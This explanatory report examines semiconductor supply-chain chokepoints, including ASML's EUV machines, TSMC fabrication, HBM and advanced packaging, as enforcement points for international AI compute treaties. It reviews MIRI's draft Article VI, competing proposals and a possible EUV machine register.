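# Semiconductor Chokepoints as Enforcement Points for International AI Compute Agreements

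## What are the chokepoints in AI chip production, and why might an agreement use them?

An AI chip is a processor designed mainly for training or running AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Several companies in several countries help produce each chip, but at a few steps, one, two or three firms supply nearly the whole world. These steps are chokepoints, meaning that so few firms or places control them that withholding their output stops or sharply limits production elsewhere.

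The United States already uses some of these chokepoints to deny China advanced chips and the means of making them. Since about 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed using them to enforce an international agreement on advanced AI. Monitors would count AI chips as factories finish them, member states might cap production, and suppliers would keep new chips out of places that nobody monitors. Some of these plans are treaties that include China, while others rely on the United States and its allies acting together without China.

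### Why count chips at all

Most people who draft such agreements worry about what AI systems can do, but they target hardware because it is easier to find. Training a large model means adjusting billions of numbers over and over against an enormous body of data, which would take an ordinary computer far too long. Developers therefore buy or rent thousands of specialised chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and run them together in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Each chip has a manufacturer, a price and a delivery address, so chips are easier to trace than code and ideas, which can be emailed across a border.

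The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists five reasons for working through computing power, or "compute": frontier AI requires it, large clusters are detectable, an owner can keep others from using it, engineers can measure it, and few companies supply it. The report adds that the ability to exclude others makes compute contested, since some countries already enforce export controls on it.

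Agreements need units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures the run's size:

total FLOP ≈ number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × seconds of running

The research group Epoch AI puts the training compute of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest run in its published findings. It estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second at peak. At a third of that speed, 100,000 H100s would need about three months for a run of Grok 4's size, and 25,000 would need nearly a year. A limit on chips is therefore in practice a limit on the pace of training, and a violator with fewer chips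 can compensate by training for longer.

AI chips differ in speed, so a simple count of them is misleading. Quantities are instead often given in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. To calculate this, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ from the specifications used, but the measure gives a sense of scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 total about 20 million H100-equivalents. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.7 million for OpenAI alone, with a plausible range from 1.25 to 2.2 million.

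Developers keep learning to get the same result from less computation, so a compute limit that constrains them today may not do so in a few years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden data centres is the first part of an enforcement scheme to fail, because a small cluster looks much like any other building. Tracking new chips from the factory holds up better, since a monitor follows each chip whatever the size of the cluster it ends up in. The paper assesses only technical feasibility, leaving aside law, commerce and sovereignty, so enforcement may be harder in practice.

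### From design to server

Nvidia designs its B300, a 2025 chip, in the United States. It owns no chip factory, and neither do Google, AMD or Amazon, its nearest rivals in AI chips. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65 per cent of the total for the companies it covers. Google came second with 976,000, and China's Huawei shipped 132,000. All of these designers use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration in every layer of the AI industry on a single scale and finds that three firms hold 74 per cent of the market for this software.

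The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Its factories, called fabs, build up the circuit in layers on discs of silicon called wafers. For each layer, a machine prints a pattern with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. This is the only complete monopoly in the chain. The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, can print fine patterns only by repeated exposure, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

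The foundry that makes the B300 is TSMC of Taiwan. By Epoch AI's estimate TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's advanced-node fabrication, the processes of 3 to 5 nanometres on which today's leading AI chips run. ("Nanometre" here is a trade name for a generation of manufacturing and no longer measures any part of the chip.)

Taiwan's share of that work is harder to pin down. Akimitsu gives 92 per cent of leading-edge logic, but that figure comes from a 2021 source. Later figures are lower, and they measure different things. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* cites an estimate by the market-research firm TrendForce, from about 2023, that Taiwan had 68 per cent of capacity at 16 nanometres and finer, and 80 per cent of capacity that uses EUV. The 80 per cent figure is the better guide because foundries use EUV to make today's leading AI chips, but it measures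 capacity rather than actual AI chip output. TSMC has also begun production in Arizona, so the company's share increasingly differs from Taiwan's. SemiMedia reports that TrendForce expects the United States to have about 28 per cent of advanced capacity by 2030.

TSMC's share is much smaller when chips of all kinds are counted, including those in cars and washing machines. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of revenue among pure foundries in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung had 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4 per cent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, puts TSMC's share at 44 per cent under a wider definition that includes companies making their own chips. For an agreement on AI, only the narrower market for making AI chips matters, and TSMC comes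 close to a monopoly there.

TSMC is not the only company that can make leading-edge chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre devices to market in early 2026, before TSMC. Those devices were processors for laptops and phones, and producing them is still some way short of making AI chips by the million. But a customer refused by TSMC would have other manufacturers to approach. Both alternatives are in the United States or South Korea, so they weaken TSMC's control over supply far more than that of an alliance that includes both countries.

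The B300 also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of vertically stacked memory chips mounted right next to the processor so that data reaches it fast enough to keep it busy. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than double the 141 gigabytes on Nvidia's earlier H200. Three firms make essentially all the HBM that these chips use: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Their shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 were 50, 33 and 18 per cent respectively (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). SK Hynix's share had been 58 per cent a quarter earlier. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein think Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, as Kwon (2026) reports in *삼성전자,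 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. They based that estimate on regional export statistics rather than company accounts.

The usual measure of concentration in such markets is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. HBM scores about 3,900 on second-quarter shares, slightly below the 4,174 that Akimitsu gives from 2025 data. The firms' rankings are changing quickly, but an agreement would depend on which firms make HBM, and no new ones have entered the market.

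Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit. In TSMC's main process, called CoWoS, the processor and the HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin slice of silicon that wires them together, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Akimitsu gives TSMC 90 per cent of this market, for a concentration index of 8,100. The firm has expanded capacity quickly. Epoch AI uses estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, and Zeng reports a target of 125,000. Demand has still exceeded capacity, and TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) describes the excess going to the packaging firms SPIL and Amkor and to Intel's rival process. The 90 per cent figure dates from 2025, so this spillover may already have reduced TSMC's share.

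Manufacturers test chips on the wafer before packaging and again as finished units, to separate working chips from scrap. An accurate count depends on this testing because a plant ships fewer chips than it starts. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make most of the test machines.

Server assembly is the last stage. Firms such as Foxconn, Quanta, Wiwynn, Dell and Supermicro mount the packaged chips on boards and combine them with thousands of cheaper parts to make servers and racks. This stage is not concentrated like the earlier ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found it much harder to trace, with work spread across Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico.

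### Visibility and control

A production step could serve an agreement in two ways. It could provide visibility, which means a monitor can learn there how many AI chips exist and where they go. It could also provide control, which is the power to stop, cap or condition output at that step. Akimitsu cites political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who make much the same distinction for banking and internet networks. They separate a "panopticon" effect, gathering information from flows that pass through a hub, from a "chokepoint" effect, denying an adversary access to the hub.

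Counting AI chips and limiting future production often require different chokepoints. A packaging plant handles every AI chip it finishes, so its records could support a count of actual units. ASML knows where its machines went, but an analyst can use that information only to estimate a fab's maximum output of all chips, including those for phones. However, a country cannot add modern EUV lines without new ASML machines, and no packaging plant has comparable control over future production.

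AI chip production is also much easier to track at some steps than at others. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic wafers, most of which went into phones, computers and other goods. (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a lower packaging share of 80 to 85 per cent once TSMC had expanded.) Counting HBM stacks is therefore roughly the same as counting AI hardware, while counting wafers requires first working out which ones are for AI chips.

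Control differs in speed as well. Epoch AI puts logic fabrication about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and packaging about eight.

| Step | What a monitor could see | What a stoppage would do |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Where printing capacity stands; no chips | Leave today's output alone, limit new fabs for years |
| Logic fabrication | Wafers for AI chips among many others | Cut shipments after about four months |
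| HBM | Memory stacks and their buyers, nearly all AI | Cut shipments after about two months, once stocks run out |
| Advanced packaging | Nearly every finished AI chip | Cut shipments after about two months |
| Server assembly | The first destination of chips | Little, since other assemblers can take the work |

The step where a stoppage would reduce chip production most changes from year to year. Packaging was the tightest step in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by HBM. Epoch AI expects memory to stay short through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious limit. Any lost output at a sold-out step means fewer chips, whereas a step with spare capacity can absorb some loss.

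Monitoring or limiting new production does not cover chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owning company. The rest include chips held by smaller firms that could be identified with more effort, and an unknown number that may be hard to find at all. Most drafters of international agreements seem to want to monitor production before limiting it. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would track chip production, three would send inspectors into fabs, and only two would cap output.

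### A treaty with China and a regime against it

How an agreement would use a chokepoint depends on who has joined. If China and the United States were both parties to a treaty, counting output at the chokepoints would help reassure each that the other was complying. The count would expose American companies most, because nearly all the HBM and CoWoS capacity goes to American designers. A cap on output at TSMC would affect Nvidia's and Google's customers first. China would have to open its own fabs to monitors, since a count taken only in Taiwan and South Korea would miss whatever Chinese firms make at home. The power to withhold supplies would be held in reserve, as a penalty for parties that cheat or withdraw and a barrier to states that never joined.

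An allied regime doesn't need China's consent, but it has no access to inspect what is inside China. The United States and the supplier states continue to supply one another and refuse to sell China the machines, the memory or the finished chips. Such a regime relies almost entirely on denying supply, and its monitoring is mostly limited to catching smugglers. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers, worth about $1.4 billion, before a new round of American export controls closed that market. In Epoch AI's figures for that quarter, the big American designers do not account for about 38 per cent of the world's HBM, which is consistent with reports that Chinese firms were stockpiling ahead of the rules. The controls stopped new sales, but they also prompted Chinese firms to stockpile beforehand, and the allies have no way to inspect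 those stockpiles.

Cutting off a country's supplies can also lead it to cut off supplies in return. China makes about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in small amounts. Akimitsu's arithmetic shows why such a cheap input matters. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in its price raises that cost by θ per cent, so even doubling the price of gallium barely changes the cost of a chip. But without the input, the factory cannot make the product at all. China put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply.

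## What do the draft agreements say about chip production?

So far, researchers and campaigners have written the treaty texts on AI chips, rather than governments. The text with the fullest rules on chip factories comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. In MIRI's text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building such a system until people know how to do it safely. The researchers think that could take decades.

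The coalition would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Grok 4's training run was about 500 times the upper limit. To make the ban enforceable, each party would put every group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities under constant monitoring. Under Article VI, monitors would follow each new chip from the factory into one of those facilities.

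### Article VI, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 makes a new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, responsible for coordinating monitoring of every plant that makes AI chips or could make them. Monitoring starts at fabrication and covers HBM, logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. The agency then tracks each chip through sale and transport to its destination. To prevent anyone from building an unmonitored supply chain, the paragraph also covers "key inputs", and in their commentary Scher and colleagues suggest including EUV machines from the start. They think monitors could distinguish AI chips from phone chips made in the same fab by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the arithmetic that dominates AI work. But only the circuits would help identify AI chips inside the fab, because the memory is added later, at packaging.

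Under paragraph 2, a plant that monitors cannot track, either because tracking is too difficult or because they have not been given access, must stop making AI chips until the agency declares its monitoring acceptable. A government that delays access therefore loses production until it grants it. The rule would apply both to TSMC's fabs and to the Chinese fabs that make Huawei's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten treat such a halt as the last resort that makes the whole approach workable, because so few plants are involved that governments could stop production if tracking failed. This is technically plausible, but it would mean ordering TSMC to stop making Nvidia's and Google's chips.

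Under Paragraph 3, if the owner closes a monitored plant or converts it to other work, the agency oversees the change and then stops monitoring.

Paragraphs 4 to 6 govern sales, and the rule depends on what is changing hands and who is buying.

| What changes hands | Among parties | To non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | The agency tracks the sale and normally approves it | The agency normally refuses |
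| Equipment for making AI chips | The Executive Council must agree to each sale | The agency normally refuses |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | No restriction | Only with the agency's approval |

"Normally" here means a legal presumption that the agency can set aside for good reason. Even a routine chip sale between parties involves some delay, because Article V requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, domestic or foreign, and lets inspectors watch the move.

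The rule in the bottom row would cover fairly ordinary electronic parts, because Scher and colleagues count any chip made on a 28-nanometre process or finer as "advanced". Foundries introduced that generation around 2011, and it still goes into cars and routers. A country that stayed out of the agreement would need the agency's permission to buy such chips.

Under the equipment rule, either the United States or China could block any sale, because they are the Executive Council's two initial members and it decides by consensus. The rule also covers sales within a country. Read literally, it would let China stop ASML from shipping a machine to TSMC's fab in Arizona, or stop Applied Materials from selling an etching tool to Intel, another American company. The United States could likewise block sales to a fab in Shanghai, which is close to what it already does through export controls.

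There is a gap between the second and third rows. The draft leaves equipment for non-AI chips unrestricted among parties, but most machines that can make phone processors can also make AI processors. A government could import tools for a phone-chip line and convert the line later. Monitors would probably notice, since paragraph 1 extends to plants that could make AI chips, but by then the country would own the machines, which the equipment rule is meant to prevent. To close the gap, the parties would have to classify machines by what they can make, regardless of what the buyer plans to make.

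Paragraph 7 allows the Executive Council to limit the world's total annual production of AI chips. The limit should leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, while preventing a party from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. The paragraph sets no number and no method for dividing the total among TSMC, Samsung or China's SMIC. The Council acts by consensus, so any cap requires the support of both the United States and China.

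How much a cap on chip production would achieve depends on how much computing a dangerous system needs. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would pass the treaty's 10^24 limit in under three hours. A state that left the treaty with even 1 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could break the limit the same day, regardless of any cap on new production. But if a dangerous system needed 10^28 FLOP, a million H100s would take nearly four months and 100,000 would take more than three years. A smaller stock would then give other countries time to respond. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

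### Why equipment faces stricter rules than chips

An AI chip is useful for a few years, but a chipmaking machine can add to a country's stock of chips for many years. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join the agreement, build up a full chip industry while enjoying the benefits of membership, and then withdraw. Shipping lithography machines to such a country could undo the agreement, whereas the harm from shipping it chips would be limited.

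Article XV of the draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. The strict rule on equipment would hardly matter if states could be trusted to comply. Scher and colleagues don't assume they will, and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

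Article VIII goes further and restricts research into better ways of making AI chips and into faster or more efficient designs. The reasoning is that monitors can track AI chips largely because making them is so complicated and concentrated, and that efficient chips draw less power and are easier to hide. The agency would monitor some of this research and ban the rest. This article could hurt chip companies more than Article VI does. Nvidia could keep selling its current chips in approved quantities, but it might not be allowed to develop their successors.

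Scher and colleagues also consider an outright ban on new AI chips as a fallback if monitors cannot track production or prevent smuggling. A ban would leave no new chips to divert, but the world would lose any benefits they could have brought in medicine, business and other permitted uses. It would also still require monitoring. Inspectors would have to visit fabs to confirm that they were making only other kinds of chip, and would face the same difficulty telling the two apart.

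A harsher version would also dismantle the existing chips and the supply chain. Scher and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own plan, because a state that breaks the agreement could move quickly while the chips exist, whereas rebuilding the whole industry might take a decade or more. They reply that good verification, backed by governments willing to enforce the rules, should be enough, and that the longer breakout time does not clearly justify switching everything off. This is a judgement about trade-offs, and it would look worse if verification turned out to be weak.

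### Who decides

The Executive Council appoints the agency's head, sets policy and the budget, and approves surprise inspections. Each member can also veto the agency's actions. Under Article VI, if relations between the two governments broke down, chip sales among parties would go ahead until one of them objected, but no equipment sale could proceed and no production cap could take effect, because each of those needs a joint decision.

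When waiting would be dangerous, the agency's director can make immediate 30-day changes to the training limits, the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster and the boundaries of restricted research. The director cannot change the chip production rules this way, so if a company found a way to make a powerful chip that fell outside the definitions, the agency would have to propose a change, which either member could veto.

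None of the other supplier countries has a seat on the Council at the start. Scher and colleagues expect that the Council may later admit states with particular leverage over AI development, which would presumably mean the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. In the meantime, it can invite parties to join its debates without a vote.

Taiwan is a harder case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing doesn't accept that it is a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept chip monitors in much the same way it accepts nuclear inspectors. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States. However, the proposed chip agency would answer to a two-member council on which China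 has a veto, unlike the IAEA.

### What the draft leaves to annexes

Article VI leaves to later annexes the exact definition of an AI chip, the definition of an AI chip factory, the full list of chipmaking equipment, the list of production steps to monitor and the methods of monitoring. Scher and colleagues describe their own numbers as best guesses. They note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA. That is a fair precedent for the monitoring methods, but a less reassuring one for the definition of an AI chip, because every other rule in the article depends on that definition.

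The working definition covers chips designed primarily for AI and possibly other hardware that could be effectively repurposed for it. Scher and colleagues admit that there is no clear line. For chips already in use, they avoid the problem by measuring computing power, regardless of what the chip was designed for. They multiply a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Any cluster that scores higher than 16 H100s must go into a declared facility, whether it consists of Nvidia's best processors or gaming cards.

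Monitors at a factory can't use this method as it stands, because a single chip isn't a cluster. They have to decide which chip products to track. An annex could set a minimum score per chip, as American export controls do, but designers could then aim just below it and customers could make up the difference by buying more chips. An annex based on HBM would be simpler to apply, but it would miss any good AI chip designed around another kind of memory.

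Small differences in these definitions can matter a lot. *Article II* of the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, counts only computing speed towards the 16-unit limit. The paper by Scher and colleagues adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, to make it harder to spread an illegal training run over many small clusters. Five of Nvidia's B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, would exceed it.

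### The other proposals

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper rather than a treaty text, describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop large training runs. It gives much less detail than the MIRI draft about who would decide, and considerably more about what would happen at chip factories.

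Under Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan, governments would give their chipmakers annual production quotas, and a company would need a licence to make more than a set amount. One model is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which each year sets how much of each controlled drug manufacturers may produce, based on expected legitimate demand. Another is OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. An international chip quota would be closer to OPEC, whose members are sovereign states that negotiate quotas and then have to enforce them on themselves, whereas the drug agency has legal power over every manufacturer it licenses. As examples of governments that would set quotas, they list the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. They do not list China, although its production would become more important as others cut back.

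Each chipmaker would record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, and national regulators, working with international teams, would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping data. A separate registry would collect production volumes, specifications and sales. A third list would cover equipment and materials in three tiers. The first includes EUV machines, design software and inspection tools, the second includes photomasks and specialty gases, and the third includes bonding machines for advanced packaging. A company that broke the rules could lose access to the listed items. Al Ramiah and colleagues would define a high-performance chip by its performance on standard AI benchmarks. Nobody would have to judge what a chip is for, but someone would have to test each new product.

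*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, and *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, do not focus on chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten classify both as relying on licences for AI developers, official approval before large training runs and switches that can shut hardware down. Aguirre would also track chip production, while *A Narrow Path* would register where chips are without monitoring the factories.

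An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap, which Miotti co-wrote, had even less on chip production, mentioning it only in the preamble as something worth safeguarding. The treaty would have banned AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, compared with 10^27 in *A Narrow Path*, and regulated those above 10^21. States would have reported their own large concentrations of hardware, and the treaty left the creation of an inspection agency to later talks.

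Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 comparison covers the MIRI draft, Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre. It also covers four studies of verification methods that are not complete agreements: Akash Wasil and colleagues, Ben Harack and colleagues, Mauricio Baker and colleagues, and Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. The table shows how Koopmanschap and Barten coded the measures that affect production.

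| Proposal | Tracks production | Caps production | Controls fab equipment | Inspects fabs | Training ban above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 10^24 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 10^25 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | No | No | No | No | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | Yes | No | No | No | 10^27 FLOP |
| Wasil and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | None set |
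| Harack and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | None set |
| Baker and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | None set |
| Scher and Thiergart | Yes | No | No | Yes | None set |

The first two rows, the only ones with a production cap or controls on fab equipment, need some corrections. Al Ramiah and colleagues do propose on-site inspections of suppliers and fabs, as well as surprise audits of production records. That makes four proposals with inspections, one of which also has a cap. The 10^25 figure is also doubtful, because Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example of the numbers that regulatory proposals tend to use, and they don't adopt a limit of their own.

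Koopmanschap and Barten's coding of the MIRI draft is roughly right but makes some measures look firmer than they are. The Council would have the power to impose the cap but might never use it. The "no" under inspections is fair for Article VI, which leaves its methods to an annex, but Article X would allow surprise inspections of any suspected site. Koopmanschap and Barten also credit the draft with limiting non-parties' access to cloud computing, which Scher and colleagues mention only as a step that governments could add.

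The training limits differ by a factor of a thousand, which affects how thorough production monitoring must be. Under a 10^27 limit, Grok 4 would have been legal, and a violator would need a very large cluster. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would take almost four months to reach that limit, while a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 in less than two weeks. A few hundred missing chips would therefore be a minor problem under the higher limit but a serious one under the lower.

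*A Narrow Path* also limits the speed of a cluster to 10^19 operations a second, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre limits it to 10^20, or roughly 100,000 H100s. A run would reach 10^27 operations in about four months at Aguirre's limit but would take more than three years at the *Narrow Path* limit, so in practice the *Narrow Path* speed limit would stop a developer long before the limit on total operations did.

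### Political will

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI. They also list the agreement's drawbacks: useful AI systems would go unbuilt, the United States would lose its lead in the technology, industry and financial markets would suffer losses, and inspections could leak secrets. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that their plan depends on political will, timely technical safeguards and international cooperation, and that they have not solved any of these problems.

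The main objection is that governments will not accept such costs, and above all that the leading country will not give up its advantage. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders would act if they understood the danger. They argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to justify action, given that governments already regulate nuclear plants and other hazards to far lower levels of risk. They want a text ready for when opinion shifts.

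This reply depends on the 10 per cent estimate. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. That is a large minority, but most respondents gave a lower figure. A government that sides with the majority has little reason to sign a ban at 10^24 FLOP. It might still want to know how many AI chips the world is making, and Article VI could serve a looser agreement almost as well as a strict one. Scher and colleagues expect several separate agreements to cover the different parts of their draft.

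Their suggested timetable also starts with smaller steps. The United States and China would first track chips independently and exchange limited declarations, then notify each other of large training runs. They would negotiate production monitoring only in the third of six stages and apply it in the fourth. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a registry of chip output could start sooner as a voluntary scheme, so that governments could see where chips were going before any treaty required companies to report it.

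## What would a register of EUV lithography machines show?

Scher and colleagues would have monitors track EUV machines from the start. The idea of accounting for chipmaking machines under an AI treaty goes back to a 2023 Stanford University study, Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. In Baker's scheme, each state would report to an international organisation the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip on its territory, and of the machines that make those chips. Baker describes the scheme to show that reliable accounting could work using methods with nuclear precedents, and expressly does not recommend it as policy.

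Baker's scheme covers chipmaking machines in general, and ASML's monopoly makes EUV machines the obvious ones to start with.

### What the machine does

For each layer of a chip, a fab deposits a material on the wafer, coats it with a light-sensitive film, prints a pattern into the film and etches away the material the pattern leaves exposed. The lithography machine prints the pattern by projecting light through or off a master copy, called a mask, and shrinking the image onto the wafer one small rectangle at a time. Turning a blank wafer into finished chips can take up to six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report*.

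A standard formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the finest feature a machine can print:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ reflects how well the chipmaker has tuned the process. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35, while a standard EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.33. At the same k₁, the EUV machine prints features about three and a half times finer. A newer type, High-NA, raises the aperture to 0.55, and ASML expects it to start supporting high-volume production in 2027.

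Chipmakers reserve EUV machines for the most intricate layers, where they save repeated exposures, and print the rest with DUV.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. The tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, which is one reason these machines need so much maintenance.

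### How many there are, and where

ASML's *Financial performance* records sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025 (44 standard and four High-NA), up from 44 in 2024. The whole fleet numbers in the low hundreds, and it is about to grow faster. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 for 2026, planned to add 30 per cent for 2027, and was looking into another 30 per cent for 2028. If ASML makes both increases and fills all of that capacity, it will deliver about 260 standard machines from 2026 to 2028.

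These sales figures can lag deliveries. ASML sometimes ships a machine before final testing is complete, finishes the tests at the customer's site, and books the revenue only when the customer formally accepts the machine. A monitor who relied on published sales would miss machines already in a fab, so a register should record each machine from the day it leaves the factory.

The main buyers of EUV machines are TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron. ASML doesn't publish how many each of them owns, and its sales by country are a poor guide because they include DUV machines and other products. China provided 29.1 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025, more than Taiwan (25.5 per cent) or South Korea (25.0 per cent), although the Netherlands does not license EUV exports to China.

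An EUV machine would be very hard to lose track of or hide. It is about the size of a bus and needs a purpose-built clean room with a heavy power supply. heise online's *Lithography systems* gives a price of €170 million to €200 million for a standard machine and about €350 million for a High-NA one. ASML needs a government licence to export an EUV machine, and its own staff install it. Afterwards its customer support staff, about 10,000 people worldwide for all its products, help keep the machines running around the clock.

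Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and partly because chips are closer to the activity governments want to regulate. These reasons conflict for EUV machines. The supply chain is narrowest at this point, with a few hundred machines to track instead of millions of pocket-sized chips, but the machines are much further than chips from AI training.

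### What the register would hold

| Entry | What a monitor could do with it |
|---|---|
| Serial number and model | Count each machine once and look up its rated speed |
| Site | Visit the machine; tell a memory fab from a processor fab |
| Owner | Know which company and which state must answer for it |
| Transfers | Follow resales and moves between fabs |
| Upgrades | Correct the machine's speed when ASML improves it |
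| Operating log | Replace assumed output with recorded exposures |
| Retirement | Confirm that someone has destroyed the machine |

ASML could supply the first line of the register, and much of the rest, from its own records. Monitors would compare those records with each state's declarations, and any serial number that no state had declared would prompt an inquiry.

Monitors could check a state's declaration against a list from ASML, which made every EUV machine used in commercial production. This is an advantage over nuclear inspection, where the IAEA had no list from a sole supplier. Baker describes how the IAEA's original system concentrated on facilities that governments had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency began investigating secret sites mainly or entirely because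 intelligence services had tipped it off.

Baker considers three ways in which a state could still make chips secretly. It could declare its machines but under-report what they produce. To catch this, Baker suggests instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on the fab's purchases of materials, and continuous monitoring of what leaves the site. The state could also hide extra machines inside a declared fab. Inspectors would look for these by searching the building and comparing it with its declared layout. Or the state could build a secret fab, which monitors would look for with satellites, supplier sales records and short-notice visits to suspicious sites.

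The supplier's list of EUV machines deals with much of the problem of hidden machines and secret fabs. Under-reported output is harder to detect because the machine is at its declared site. Baker judges that a combination of methods, including instruments on the machines, has at least a 90 per cent chance of catching each kind of attempt to get large numbers of chips to undeclared sites. Baker bases this judgement on an analogy with nuclear inspection, and chipmakers have not yet tested such instruments for this purpose.

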